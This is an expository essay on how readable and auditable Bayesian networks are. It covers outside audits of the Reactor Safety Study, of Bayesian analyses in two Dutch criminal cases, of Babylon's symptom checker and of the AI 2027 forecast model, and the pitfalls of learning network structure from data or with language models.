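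Pradhan and colleagues worked on the 448-node CPCS network with a program called Netview, which displayed selected parts of the network and kept track of different versions. This is a sensible way to work on a network that large, because engineers can check one region at a time and see what has changed, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined the whole network.

### Why did they not keep growing?

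In the repository's November 2022 list, MUNIN still has the most nodes, with 1,041. QMR-DT has more than four times as many, but only two layers, and its builders converted an existing knowledge base. The repository collects well-known examples rather than every network, so it does not show exactly when hand-built networks stopped growing. *bnRep* (2024), a newer collection of networks from the academic literature, still lists easier elicitation from experts as an advantage of the format, so building by hand has not disappeared.

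Edward Shortliffe, who helped develop MYCIN, recalled in his foreword to Heckerman's book that researchers had abandoned formal probability in the 1970s because they thought it would require false independence assumptions, too many probabilities and too much computation. They also worried about the mental effort of revising large tables.

By 1991, several of these objections had good answers. Similarity networks helped with the false independences, and partitions and the noisy-OR reduced the number of judgments needed. Better algorithms made the computation more practical, although it remained hard in the worst case. Revision was a harder problem. Partitions also helped with it, but Nathwani still needed a full working day just to inspect Pathfinder's graph.

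Builders also lacked established methods for large projects. Mahoney wrote in 1996 that their problems had become far more complex, but the literature on how to build networks had not kept up. She recommended treating a large network like any other large engineering project, with early prototypes and planned evaluation.

Heckerman and colleagues believed that even experts could not grasp all the subtle dependencies in a large medical field, and they themselves had to rely on many assumptions of independence. They also thought measurement was an impractical replacement for expert judgment. Some of Pathfinder's probabilities were around one in a million, and they expected that measuring the system's probabilities experimentally would take a great deal of time and money.

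## Have outsiders ever audited such a model?

An outsider might catch mistakes that Nathwani could not find by testing Pathfinder against his own judgment, but would first have to understand the model. The best-documented outside audits examined models related to Bayesian networks: the fault trees that nuclear engineers use, the Bayesian calculations that a physicist wrote for Dutch prosecutors, and a simulation that forecasts progress in AI. Outsiders also criticized a medical app that ran on a Bayesian network, but they couldn't see the network.

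### A reactor study nearly a foot thick

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, to estimate how likely serious accidents were at commercial nuclear reactors. The study took three years and cost $3 million, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of reactors in 1975.

No commercial reactor's core had ever melted, so the team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones and instead calculated it from the failures of individual parts. An event tree starts from one event, such as a broken pipe, and follows the possible consequences forward. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to the combinations of earlier failures that could cause it, joined by "and" and "or". Giving each "and" or "or" a table of zeros and ones converts a fault tree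 into a Bayesian network, so the two kinds of model are explicit in the same sense.

The NRC published the final study in October 1975 and said in a press release that a given person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), attacked the calculations. After Congressman Morris Udall also expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed a seven-member review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Some members had previously criticized the study, some had defended it, and others had not been involved. The group had the complete report, a year to work on it, and help from the NRC's staff, the industry and the critics.

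The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the study "inscrutable". The study had a main report of about 150 pages and eleven appendices, and was nearly a foot thick. Every member of the review group had tried to find out how it treated some subject and had ended up going from the main report to one appendix after another. About thirty pages on one topic appeared twice, word for word, without warning. Readers often could not reproduce a calculation without undue hardship.

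Those thirty pages dealt with common-cause failure, which was also one of the study's main weaknesses. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that causes all three failures at once, the accident is about a hundred times as likely. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that burning cables in a single tray could disable safety systems. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that the study had covered such failures completely, or that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the overall risk as it concluded.

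A reader can check every branch of a fault tree and still miss a common cause that the builders left out, just as nothing in the alarm network's tables would point to burnt toast. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, so they thought builders should aim to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions.

The group was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. Some faults made reactors look safer than they were, while others made them look more dangerous because the study used cautious regulatory values for uncertain numbers and gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency.

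The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had already examined essentially the same issues in more detail. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports general agreement on most of them, but maintains that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. So two groups of reviewers could find much the same faults in the same model and still disagree about how those faults affected its results.

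Despite their criticisms, Lewis and colleagues thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever justify high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show. The model had already proved useful for one type of reactor, where it showed that a check valve problem contributed most to the probability of a meltdown. Engineers had since dealt with the problem in those reactors.

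### What the NRC did about it

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, accepted that the peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It ordered its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study and to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as the Lewis group had recommended.

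The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that later studies of individual plants assumed that aging would cause no damage and that reactor pressure vessels could not fail, although the Yankee Rowe plant had to shut down because its vessel had become brittle. The studies also assumed that workers would make far fewer mistakes than experience at real plants suggested. Critics could compare these assumptions with what had happened in practice because the studies stated them, which is one advantage of explicit models.

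Outside review has since become a routine part of using these models in the United States. In 2002, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first issued a standard that sets requirements for a plant's risk model and calls for a peer review by people who did not work on the part they are reviewing. To use the model in a licensing application, the plant's owner must resolve the reviewers' findings or explain why they don't affect the application.

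The NRC also keeps its own risk models of US plants, the SPAR models. Its analysts can use them to estimate how serious an equipment failure was without relying only on the owner's figures. When the NRC's model and the owner's disagree, both sides have a reason to look for a mistake, although experiments in which several teams modeled the same plant show that results can also differ for other reasons. The NRC's models are not fully independent, because they draw on information from the owners.

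### Two criminal cases in the Netherlands

In 1993, someone killed a woman in her son's restaurant in the Dutch city of Breda. Courts convicted three young men and three young women, mainly because the women had confessed, but the Supreme Court reopened the case in 2012. For the new trial, the prosecution submitted an 80-page Bayesian analysis by Frans Alkemade, a climate physicist. He put the probability that at least one of the six was involved at 99.7%. The investigating judge asked Henry Prakken, a specialist in AI and legal argument, to assess Alkemade's analysis. Prakken delivered a 41-page report two months later.

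Alkemade also analyzed a series of small fires in the town of Oosterland. A court had acquitted the suspect, and on appeal the prosecution submitted a 79-page report that put the probability of his involvement in several of the fires at 99.8% or more. Prakken assessed this report too, over five months. Alkemade replied in writing, and Prakken responded.

Both analyses had the form of a naive Bayes classifier. Alkemade started with prior odds and multiplied them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, a procedure he compared to a spreadsheet. This can give the wrong probability when one piece of evidence depends on another. In the alarm network, the neighbor's call adds no evidence of fire once we know the alarm is ringing, but someone who multiplied by a separate likelihood ratio for the call would raise the probability of fire from 14.0% to about 57%.

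The two men disagreed about several parts of the analyses:

| Subject of the dispute | Alkemade's analysis | Prakken's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A number | If the arson suspect and another suspect were innocent, the probability that they would be best friends was 1 in 200, assuming 200 possible best friends in a town of 2,400 | Both were outsiders with similar lifestyles, so their friendship could be considerably more likely |
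| The structure | Some evidence helped to set the prior odds, but the later likelihood ratios took no account of it | The ratios should have taken it into account, unless Alkemade could show that the pieces of evidence were independent |
| A hypothesis | If the Breda suspects were guilty, it was certain that two of them would work next door to the restaurant and know three others whom an informant had named | "Guilty" meant only that at least one of the six was involved, so the two neighbors could be innocent |
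| An inference | Fifteen unrelated fires in six months were very improbable, so the fires were almost certainly related | This confuses the probability of the fires if they were unrelated with the probability that they were unrelated |

The hypothesis combined too many possibilities. "At least one of the six" covers 63 combinations of guilty people, and it is hard to see how one piece of evidence could be certain under all of them. The objection to the inference is also correct. If fifteen fires in six months were equally improbable whether or not they were related, the court could not use the number of fires to judge whether they were related.

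Prakken could make such precise objections because Alkemade had written his assumptions down. If Alkemade had said only that the friendship looked suspicious, there would have been no "1 in 200" to challenge. Alkemade argued that his Oosterland report was valuable because it showed the court which questions it had to answer, not because it gave a reliable final probability. Prakken replied that choosing the right questions also requires expertise in the evidence.

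Prakken reports that the court of appeal in the Breda case ruled against the Bayesian method as it then stood. It accepted Alkemade as an expert but disregarded his conclusions, and convicted all six again, mainly because new evidence supported the confessions. The Oosterland court also disregarded his report, citing Prakken's criticism, and convicted the suspect of seven fires and acquitted him of nine. Neither court asked anyone to correct Alkemade's probabilities, and neither judgment establishes whether they were too high, since both courts reasoned without using probabilities. Most of this account comes from one side of the dispute, as Prakken acknowledges.

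Legal scholars still disagree about whether such models belong in court. Mackor (2025) examines the question in four later Dutch rulings and discusses the Supreme Court's silence on it. *In Defence of Subjectivity*, a comment on her article by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), addresses the problem of prior probabilities and argues for "a transparent trial".

### A medical network that outsiders could not see

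Babylon Health, a British company, offered a symptom checker that suggested possible causes and advised people whether to seek care. In 2018, its researchers described the system behind it as a probabilistic graphical model that linked diseases, symptoms and risk factors. They claimed it had done about as well as doctors on written test cases. Babylon's staff could inspect the model's probabilities, as the builders of QMR-DT could. But the company did not publish the full network, so outside doctors had to judge it by its results.

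In a letter to *The Lancet* the same year, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticized the company's evaluation. Doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms, and the researchers had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant. One of the seven doctors in the comparison had also performed poorly, which made the system look better. They concluded that the study did not offer convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. All their objections concerned the test, because they had no way to examine the network.

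David Watkins, a London oncologist, tried out Babylon's symptom checker as a patient might and posted online the results he considered dangerous. In 2020, Babylon responded that he had run about 2,400 tests and that its clinicians had found genuine errors in 20 of them. Watkins could show that the advice was bad, but he could not tell whether it came from a false probability, a missing arrow, or a part of the software outside the network. No one outside the company could check its count of 20 either.

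An explicit structure doesn't help outsiders who can't see it, so Babylon's network was no more transparent to Watkins than a neural network would have been.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. An accompanying simulation forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply. The simulation defines its variables and probability distributions in about 300 lines of published code, though it is not a Bayesian network.

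Two months later, on June 19, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), which was almost as long as the description of the model. titotal said they were a computational physicist, not an AI expert, and had written the critique in their spare time. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, answered questions and checked the draft for factual errors.

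The most striking fault concerned the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. One version of the model, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%, started at 15 minutes and assumed that the horizon would double in 4.5 months. Each further doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is therefore

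4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years. The starting point hardly matters. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, it would need 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes, and under the formula those would take about 44 months. These results depend on the 10%, which the original model treated as certain.

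titotal defended the use of such a curve as a short-term approximation in principle, but found little evidence for this one. Another curve with three adjustable numbers fitted the past data about equally well. It predicted a time horizon of a few months for 2030, where a fitted version of the forecasters' curve predicted an infinite one.

Other faults were discovered only because the code was public. The written description of the forecasters' preferred method included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The curve gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for when AI would match the best human score. But the code used dates that each forecaster had chosen instead of this curve, and Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031. He said that the curve had "informed" the choices. Someone who read only the description could easily have thought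 that the simulation used the curve.

titotal also ran the model backward. It implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters estimated elsewhere that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%. Nobody could have found this contradiction by reading the parameters one at a time.

Lifland replied for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. He acknowledged several mistakes, promised to correct most of them and awarded titotal $500. A graph that the group had promoted did not represent the model's typical results, and he agreed to drop one of the arguments for the accelerating curve. But he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that forecasters should include important factors even where they lack data. He later added that changes prompted by the critique could plausibly shift the group's median date significantly.

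Other readers thought titotal had gone too far in places. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, for example, expresses gratitude for the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

In December 2025, the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research. titotal had criticized that part of the old model, but the critique may not have caused the change. Visitors to the new model's website can replace the group's assumptions with their own. A follow-up post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), lists the models' outputs separately from the forecasters' overall judgments.

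### What the auditors needed

Outsiders needed documentation that matched the model, as well as access to the model itself. The Lewis group struggled because the explanation of a calculation could be scattered over several volumes. titotal examined a much smaller model, but still had to compare the description with the code line by line to discover that they differed.

Each audit also had gaps in expertise. Human error was central to the Reactor Safety Study, but nobody in the Lewis group specialized in it. The group consulted experts, who thought the human-error estimates were well done given the weak data, but it conceded that nobody had reviewed them in depth. Prakken argued that a reliable analysis of the Breda case would require knowledge of rigor mortis, blood stains, confessions and much else, and that one person is unlikely to have all of it. titotal mostly declined to judge the forecasters'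 estimates of how long AI would take to overcome its remaining weaknesses.

The auditors made mistakes too. Prakken claimed that one of Alkemade's probabilities did not follow from the others, and later admitted that it did. titotal accused the forecasters of a falsehood because their description left out the dates they had chosen, then apologized after finding the dates in a table. Both exchanges were in writing, which made the errors easier to find and correct.

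Auditing even a small model takes a lot of time, and none of these auditors checked every number. A selective reader can easily miss mistakes. *The practical value of flawed models* gives a first-hand account of exploring the AI 2027 code before titotal's critique appeared. The writer distrusted the accelerating curve enough to switch it off, but didn't fully see how strange it was and missed several other faults. One reader's failure to find a mistake is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

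Finally, somebody has to be able to make the builders respond. titotal could not, and depended on the forecasters' goodwill. The Dutch courts had the power to disregard an analysis and used it. The NRC could order its own staff to act, but did not when critics first objected. It received more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft of the Reactor Safety Study and announced that it had considered them all carefully. Lewis and colleagues found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some of the sound criticisms, and that part of the NRC's staff had developed something close to a "siege mentality". The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study only after Congress took an interest and a review group appointed by the commission confirmed many of the faults.

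## What stays readable when a network is learned from data?

The auditors in these cases examined choices people had made. A program can also build a Bayesian network from recorded data, and then no one may be able to explain why an arrow is there.

Filling in the tables is the easier part. Once someone has drawn the arrows, a program can count from records how often the alarm rang on steamy evenings without a fire and enter that frequency in the table. A reader with the same records can check the entry by counting again, which nobody could do with Nathwani's judgments.

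Finding the arrows, known as structure learning, is much harder because there are so many possible graphs. Three variables allow 25 graphs. Each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 27 combinations, but two of these are ruled out because their arrows form a loop. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 130 years to check them all.

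### Two ways to find the arrows

One approach gives each graph a score and searches for a high one. Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, describe a common score, the BIC:

score = log-likelihood − ½ × log(number of records) × number of probabilities

The log-likelihood measures how well the network fits the records, and the rest of the score is a penalty for complexity. The simplest search method, hill climbing, usually starts with no arrows. At each step it adds, removes or reverses one arrow, choosing the change that improves the score most, and it stops when no single change improves the score.

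Suppose we have records of fire, steam and alarms from 100,000 evenings in similar homes, in exactly the proportions that the alarm network predicts. Sometimes an arrow would improve the score equally in either direction. Suppose the program then points it away from whichever variable comes first in the data file. The result depends on the order of the columns:

| Step | Columns: Alarm, Fire, Steam | Columns: Steam, Fire, Alarm |
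|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds Alarm → Steam (+9,280) | Adds Steam → Alarm (+9,280) |
| 2 | Adds Alarm → Fire (+2,440) | Adds Fire → Alarm (+3,490) |
| 3 | Adds Fire → Steam (+1,050) | Stops |
| 4 | Stops | |

The program recovers the original network with the second order. With the first, which is alphabetical, it learns a network in which alarms cause fires, and it adds a link between fire and steam that the original doesn't have. The correct network scores slightly higher, but the program can't reach it because no single change to the wrong network improves the score, and adding more evenings in the same proportions wouldn't help.

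The wrong network still gives the correct posterior probabilities, because a network that joins every pair of variables can represent any set of probabilities. It gives a probability of fire of 14.0% when the alarm rings and 1.9% once someone finds steam. Testing only its predictions would therefore not reveal the error.

The other main approach tests which variables are independent. In the same records, fire and steam are unrelated overall, but on evenings when the alarm rang, steam makes fire less likely. A program that looks for this pattern would draw arrows from Fire and Steam to Alarm, and none between Fire and Steam. It would get this example right whatever the column order. But 100 evenings of records would include only about one fire, too few for the tests to be reliable. Kitson and Constantinou point out that mistakes in these tests tend to lead to more mistakes later.

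### Arrows that data cannot settle

The direction of some arrows remains undetermined even with unlimited data. The networks X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are independent once we know Y. Networks with different arrows that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and we can't tell them apart from observations alone unless we make further assumptions. The network X → Y ← Z isn't equivalent to these three, because its X and Z are independent until we learn Y.

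If we leave steam out of the records, we can reverse both arrows in the chain from Fire through Alarm to the neighbor's Call and recalculate the tables. The reversed network starts with a 10.1% probability of a call. The probability that the alarm rings is 53.8% if there is a call and 1.5% if there isn't, and the probability of a fire is 14.0% if the alarm rings and 0.05% if it doesn't. This network gives the same 7.6% probability of fire after a call as the original. But if we read its arrows as causes, we would conclude that disconnecting the neighbor's phone cuts the probability of fire from 1% to about 0.26%.

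Two networks are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and, wherever two unconnected variables both point to a third in one network, they do so in the other. In the five-variable version of the alarm network, therefore, only the arrow between Steam and Mirror can point either way. The arrow from Alarm to Call is fixed, because reversing it would make Alarm a common effect of Fire and Call, which are unconnected. Recording steam thus settles the direction of the arrow between Alarm and Call.

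The share of reversible arrows varies greatly between networks. According to Kitson and Constantinou, it is zero for MILDEW, 9% for ALARM and 63% for Pathfinder. In an 11-variable network that describes signals between proteins, all 17 arrows are reversible.

### When does an arrow mean a cause?

Even an arrow whose direction is fixed shows a cause only under certain assumptions. Kitson and Constantinou list several that often fail in practice. In the alarm example, they would mean:

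- **No hidden common causes.** If an old boiler leaks steam and also starts fires, but the records don't mention it, a program may draw an arrow between Fire and Steam.
- **Faithfulness.** This means that the data contain no independences beyond those the true graph implies. If steam also switched on a fan that kept the alarm quiet exactly often enough to cancel the effect, steam and the alarm would look unrelated.
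- **Accurate and complete records.** A sensor that often misses steam would leave some of steam's influence unexplained, and the program might add arrows to account for it.

The causes must also not form a loop, and each variable must be independent of everything it doesn't affect once we know its direct causes. A reader can't check any of these conditions by looking at the learned graph.

Experiments can settle causal questions that observations leave open. If someone presses the alarm's test button a hundred times and no fires follow, the arrow from Alarm to Fire is probably wrong. Such experiments are often slow, expensive or unethical in medicine or public policy, which is one reason people want to learn causes from existing records.

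### Column order, noise and units

Column order also causes errors in a standard test network. Kitson and Constantinou (2025), in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, followed a hill-climbing program as it learned the eight-variable Asia network from 10,000 simulated patients, with the columns in alphabetical order. The first arrow, from bronchitis to shortness of breath, could have pointed either way and happened to be right. The direction of the second was also arbitrary, but the program wrongly pointed it from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" to lung cancer, which led it to add a false arrow later from lung cancer to tuberculosis.

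In their 2022 study, Kitson and Constantinou measured this effect on 16 networks with 8 to 109 variables. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of learned arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the program finds. They did not penalize the programs for arrow directions that no data could determine. The table shows the average change for hill climbing with 1,000 to a million records.

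| Change | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| From the worst column order to the best | +0.412 |
| From alphabetical order to the best | +0.215 |
| 100 times as many records | +0.161 |
| A different scoring formula | +0.028 to +0.038 |

Even alphabetical order, an ordinary choice, had a larger effect than having 100 times as much data. The worst order is a deliberate extreme, and nobody can choose the best one without already knowing the answer. The three programs based only on independence tests were much less sensitive to order, with average changes of 0.02 to 0.10 between the worst and best orders. With fewer than 1,000 records, the amount of data mattered more than the order.

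The 2025 paper's remedy is to work out an order from the data instead of taking it from the file. This made the results almost completely stable. It also raised the average F1 score of Tabu, a search method that improves on hill climbing, from 0.44 to 0.50 on 17 networks with categorical variables, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.53 on seven networks with continuous variables. Even when a program gives everyone the same graph, many of the arrows can still be wrong.

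Part of the problem is the score itself. Averaged over samples of 100 to 100,000 records, the true network scored lower than a graph with no arrows in nine of the 17 categorical cases. MILDEW did especially badly because the score heavily penalizes its 540,150 probabilities. With enough data, the true network would score at least as well as the empty graph, but few people have that much.

These experiments used clean data generated from known networks. In *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*, Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020) deliberately damaged such data by deleting some values, falsifying others, merging categories and removing whole variables. They ran 15 algorithms on data from six networks and learned about 10,000 graphs. When they applied all four kinds of damage together, mostly at a rate of 5% each, accuracy fell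 by 30% to 37%.

Tabu was the most accurate algorithm on clean data, but on noisy data plain hill climbing did slightly better by all three measures. Constantinou and colleagues concluded that a graph with a better score is not necessarily closer to the true graph. Their noise was random, but mistakes in real records often follow a pattern, so the loss of accuracy in practice could be larger or smaller.

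When the variables are continuous, changing a column from meters to millimeters could change the arrows in the learned network. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that in typical simulated data, variables later in the causal order tend to vary more. Some newer algorithms owed their remarkable results to this pattern, and a simple baseline could match them. When Reisach and colleagues put all the variables on a common scale, the same algorithms failed to find the true graph or even an equivalent one.

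### How much confidence does each arrow deserve?

A learned graph doesn't show which arrows had strong support and which were close calls. Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (2013), in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, proposed measuring each arrow's support with the bootstrap, a method that imitates collecting the data again. From 1,000 records, the program draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It learns a graph from the new set and repeats the process, for instance 100 times. The confidence in an arrow is the share of graphs that contain it.

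They tested the method on ALARM and two larger networks, using 100 to 1,000 simulated records. Arrows with high confidence were rarely false, even in small samples, and most of the errors were true arrows that the method left out. Features such as whether one variable comes before another were more reliable than individual arrows. Confidence estimates are probably the most useful thing a builder can add to a learned graph, because readers can use them to decide which parts to check more closely.

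The right confidence threshold is difficult to choose. *Measures of Variability for Bayesian Network Graphical Structures* (2010) explains that it depends on the data. The bootstrap also measures only how much the result depends on the particular sample. In the alphabetical example above, almost every resampled data set would lead the program to the same false link between Fire and Steam, which would then get a confidence near 100%. Friedman and colleagues restarted their searches from randomly altered graphs, which makes this error less likely. But resampling would never reveal the boiler, because the data don't record it.

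Another remedy is to combine graphs from different algorithms, whose mistakes may not coincide.

### Twenty-nine algorithms and one pandemic

Constantinou, Kitson and colleagues (2023) tried this on real data in *Open problems in causal structure learning*. They collected data on 17 variables over 866 days of the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK, including infections, hospital patients, deaths, lockdowns and mobility. They also drew their own graph with 37 arrows, although none of them was an epidemiologist. They then ran 64 experiments with 29 algorithms, including methods that averaged groups of graphs.

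The learned graphs had between 7 and 98 links. Much of the difference came from the format of the data. When hill climbing and Tabu used continuous measurements, each produced 87 links, and the networks would have needed about 20 million probabilities, far too many to estimate from 866 days of records. When the researchers first sorted the measurements into four levels, such as "low" and "very high", the same algorithms produced networks with about 600 probabilities.

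Turning a learned graph into the researchers' own took between 30 and 90 changes. A graph with no arrows would have needed 37, fewer than most of the learned ones. Counting changes favors graphs with few arrows, as several of the same researchers had noted in their study of noise, so this comparison is somewhat unfair. The researchers' graph could also be wrong. But the learned graphs also differed from each other, so they couldn't all be right.

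Averaging made the graphs less extreme and usually moved them closer to the researchers' graph. The seven averages kept an arrow if roughly a third of the graphs in a group contained it. Constantinou and colleagues compared these averages with a few relationships they were fairly sure of:

| Expected relationship | Averages that link the two (out of 7) | Averages with the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
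| Hospitalizations affect deaths | 7 | 0 |
| Hospital admissions affect the number of patients in the hospital or on ventilators | 7 | 3 |
| Lockdowns affect mobility | 7 | 2 |
| Hospitalizations affect lockdowns | 2 | 0 |

The programs were good at finding which things are related but bad at finding which causes which. The result in the last row also arose because the programs treated each day as a separate record, so they could not represent the loop in which hospitalizations lead to lockdowns, which later reduce hospitalizations.

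The graphs also supported conflicting advice. Depending on which average graph was used, COVID-19 deaths were most sensitive to hospitalizations, the virus variant or lockdowns, or not sensitive to any variable. Yet even very different graphs predicted the data about equally well, so a health ministry could choose the network with the best predictions and still get the wrong answer about what to do.

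### Variables that nobody named

So far every node has stood for a column in the data. Some algorithms also add hidden variables, which the data don't record. Suppose ten yes-or-no symptoms share one unrecorded yes-or-no cause. A network that includes the cause needs only 21 probabilities, but one that leaves it out may have to link every pair of symptoms, which takes 1,023.

The smaller network is much easier to survey, but the new variable has no name, so the reader has to guess what it stands for. A program might explain the link between fires and steam by adding a variable H that makes both more likely. H could stand for an old boiler, or for guests who smoke and take long showers. We could even swap H's two values throughout the tables without changing any prediction.

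Algorithms may also disagree about which variables share a hidden cause. Constantinou and colleagues ran nine of their COVID-19 experiments with algorithms that can mark a pair of variables as sharing one. Only two pairs were marked in at least three of the nine experiments.

Learned networks can be far larger than any that people have built by hand. Researchers used a supercomputer to learn genome-scale networks of thale cress, a small plant, from more than 168 million measurements. The nodes, at least, are genes that a biologist can look up.

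Google's Rephil is a system for identifying the topics of a text. A talk announcement on Meetup describes its model as "a giant Bayesian network with concepts as nodes". An algorithm derived the concepts from terabytes of text, without anyone specifying them in advance. As a result, "apple pie" shares topics with "chocolate cake" but has little in common with "apple ipod". Kevin Murphy's textbook *Machine Learning* (2012) describes a network with about 12 million nodes for words, a million for hidden clusters and 350 million links.

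Reading Rephil at one minute per link would take almost 3,000 years of full-time work. Someone could still inspect one cluster by listing the words it makes most likely, and a list like "pie", "cake" and "recipe" is easy to interpret. But that interpretation is only an informed guess about one node out of a million. Although Rephil is a Bayesian network, in practice a person could read about as much of it as they could of a large neural network.

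### Networks drafted by language models

Language models can supply the names that these algorithms leave out. Given a list of variables or a description of a problem, they can propose arrows and probabilities, or write a probabilistic program (code that defines a probability model). They draw on what people have written about the subject and may not need any records.

Early results were encouraging for single arrows. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported 97% accuracy at saying which variable causes the other in a standard set of pairs. They also found that the models had memorized part of the data set. Even if the 97% held for new pairs and the mistakes were independent, a model would have only about a one in four chance of getting the direction of all 46 of ALARM's arrows right. It would also have to identify the 620 pairs that have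 no arrow.

Whole networks have proved harder to elicit from language models. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) gave several copies of a language model different professional backgrounds, asked each for a network and combined the answers by majority vote. Accuracy fell considerably as the networks grew. Some well-known networks were useless as tests because they were already in the models' training data.

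In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the probabilities in 80 published networks. The answers were better than random or uniform probabilities. This is a weak test, but it suggests that such answers could serve as a starting point where records are scarce.

A language model may also write a different probabilistic model each time someone gives it the same informal description. Justin Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025) uses this variation by having the language model write many probabilistic programs, running them all and averaging the results, with more weight on programs that fit the data. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement between drafts, but a reviewer who wants to know where a prediction came from has many programs to read instead of one.

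Language models are much better now than in the earliest of these experiments, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. A more lasting gap is that all four papers evaluated the models against benchmarks, existing networks or data, and none tested whether a human reviewer would notice a wrong arrow. This matters for the AI safety proposals in which machines would write the world model. A reviewer may notice a false arrow in a learned graph because it looks odd, such as one that makes an alarm a cause of fires, but a false arrow from a language model is more likely to resemble something a specialist might have drawn.

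### What do constraints and sparsity restore?

People can improve a learned network by ruling out arrows that make no sense. In the alarm example, forbidding arrows from Alarm to Fire and from Alarm to Steam is enough for hill climbing to find the correct network, whatever the column order. In the COVID-19 data, a rule that nothing can influence the season would be equally safe.

Such constraints are easy to add, and readers can check them without statistics. They also mean that a person again decides some of the arrows. But if an expert wrongly forbids an arrow, the data can't restore it. For example, if the neighbor sometimes sees smoke before the alarm rings, a rule against an arrow from Fire to Call would keep that direct link out of the network.

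Some constraints come from the software rather than an expert. The algorithms that Constantinou and colleagues ran on a mixture of continuous and categorical data did not allow a continuous variable to be the parent of a categorical one. Lockdown was categorical and the number of hospital patients was continuous, so these algorithms could never have found that full hospitals lead to lockdowns. A reader who didn't know about this rule might have taken the missing arrow for something learned from the data.

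The other common remedy is sparsity, or keeping the number of arrows low, for instance by limiting how many parents a variable can have. One algorithm in the COVID-19 study gave a single variable 15 parents. If all 16 variables had four levels, that variable's probability table would need more than three billion probabilities, compared with 192 if it had three parents.

But sparser networks are not always more accurate. When Kitson and Constantinou multiplied the complexity penalty by five in 2022, the number of arrows per variable changed by about 20%, and the average F1 score fell by 0.08. A strict penalty also tends to remove arrows for rare events, because few records support them. If the data covered 100 evenings in the same proportions as before and the penalty were twice the usual one, hill climbing would keep the link between steam and the alarm but leave out the one between fire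 and the alarm.

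## Do the names of variables show what they stand for?

Anyone who can read the words "alarm" and "fire" knows to forbid an arrow from Alarm to Fire. The program that searches for the network doesn't use these words, because it calculates with only the records, the arrows and the probabilities. If people need the names to check a network, then some of its apparent transparency comes from what readers already know.

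### Suggestive names

In a 1976 article, the AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of suggestive names in AI programs, calling them "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a summary of the article also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that such names describe what a programmer wants a program to do rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

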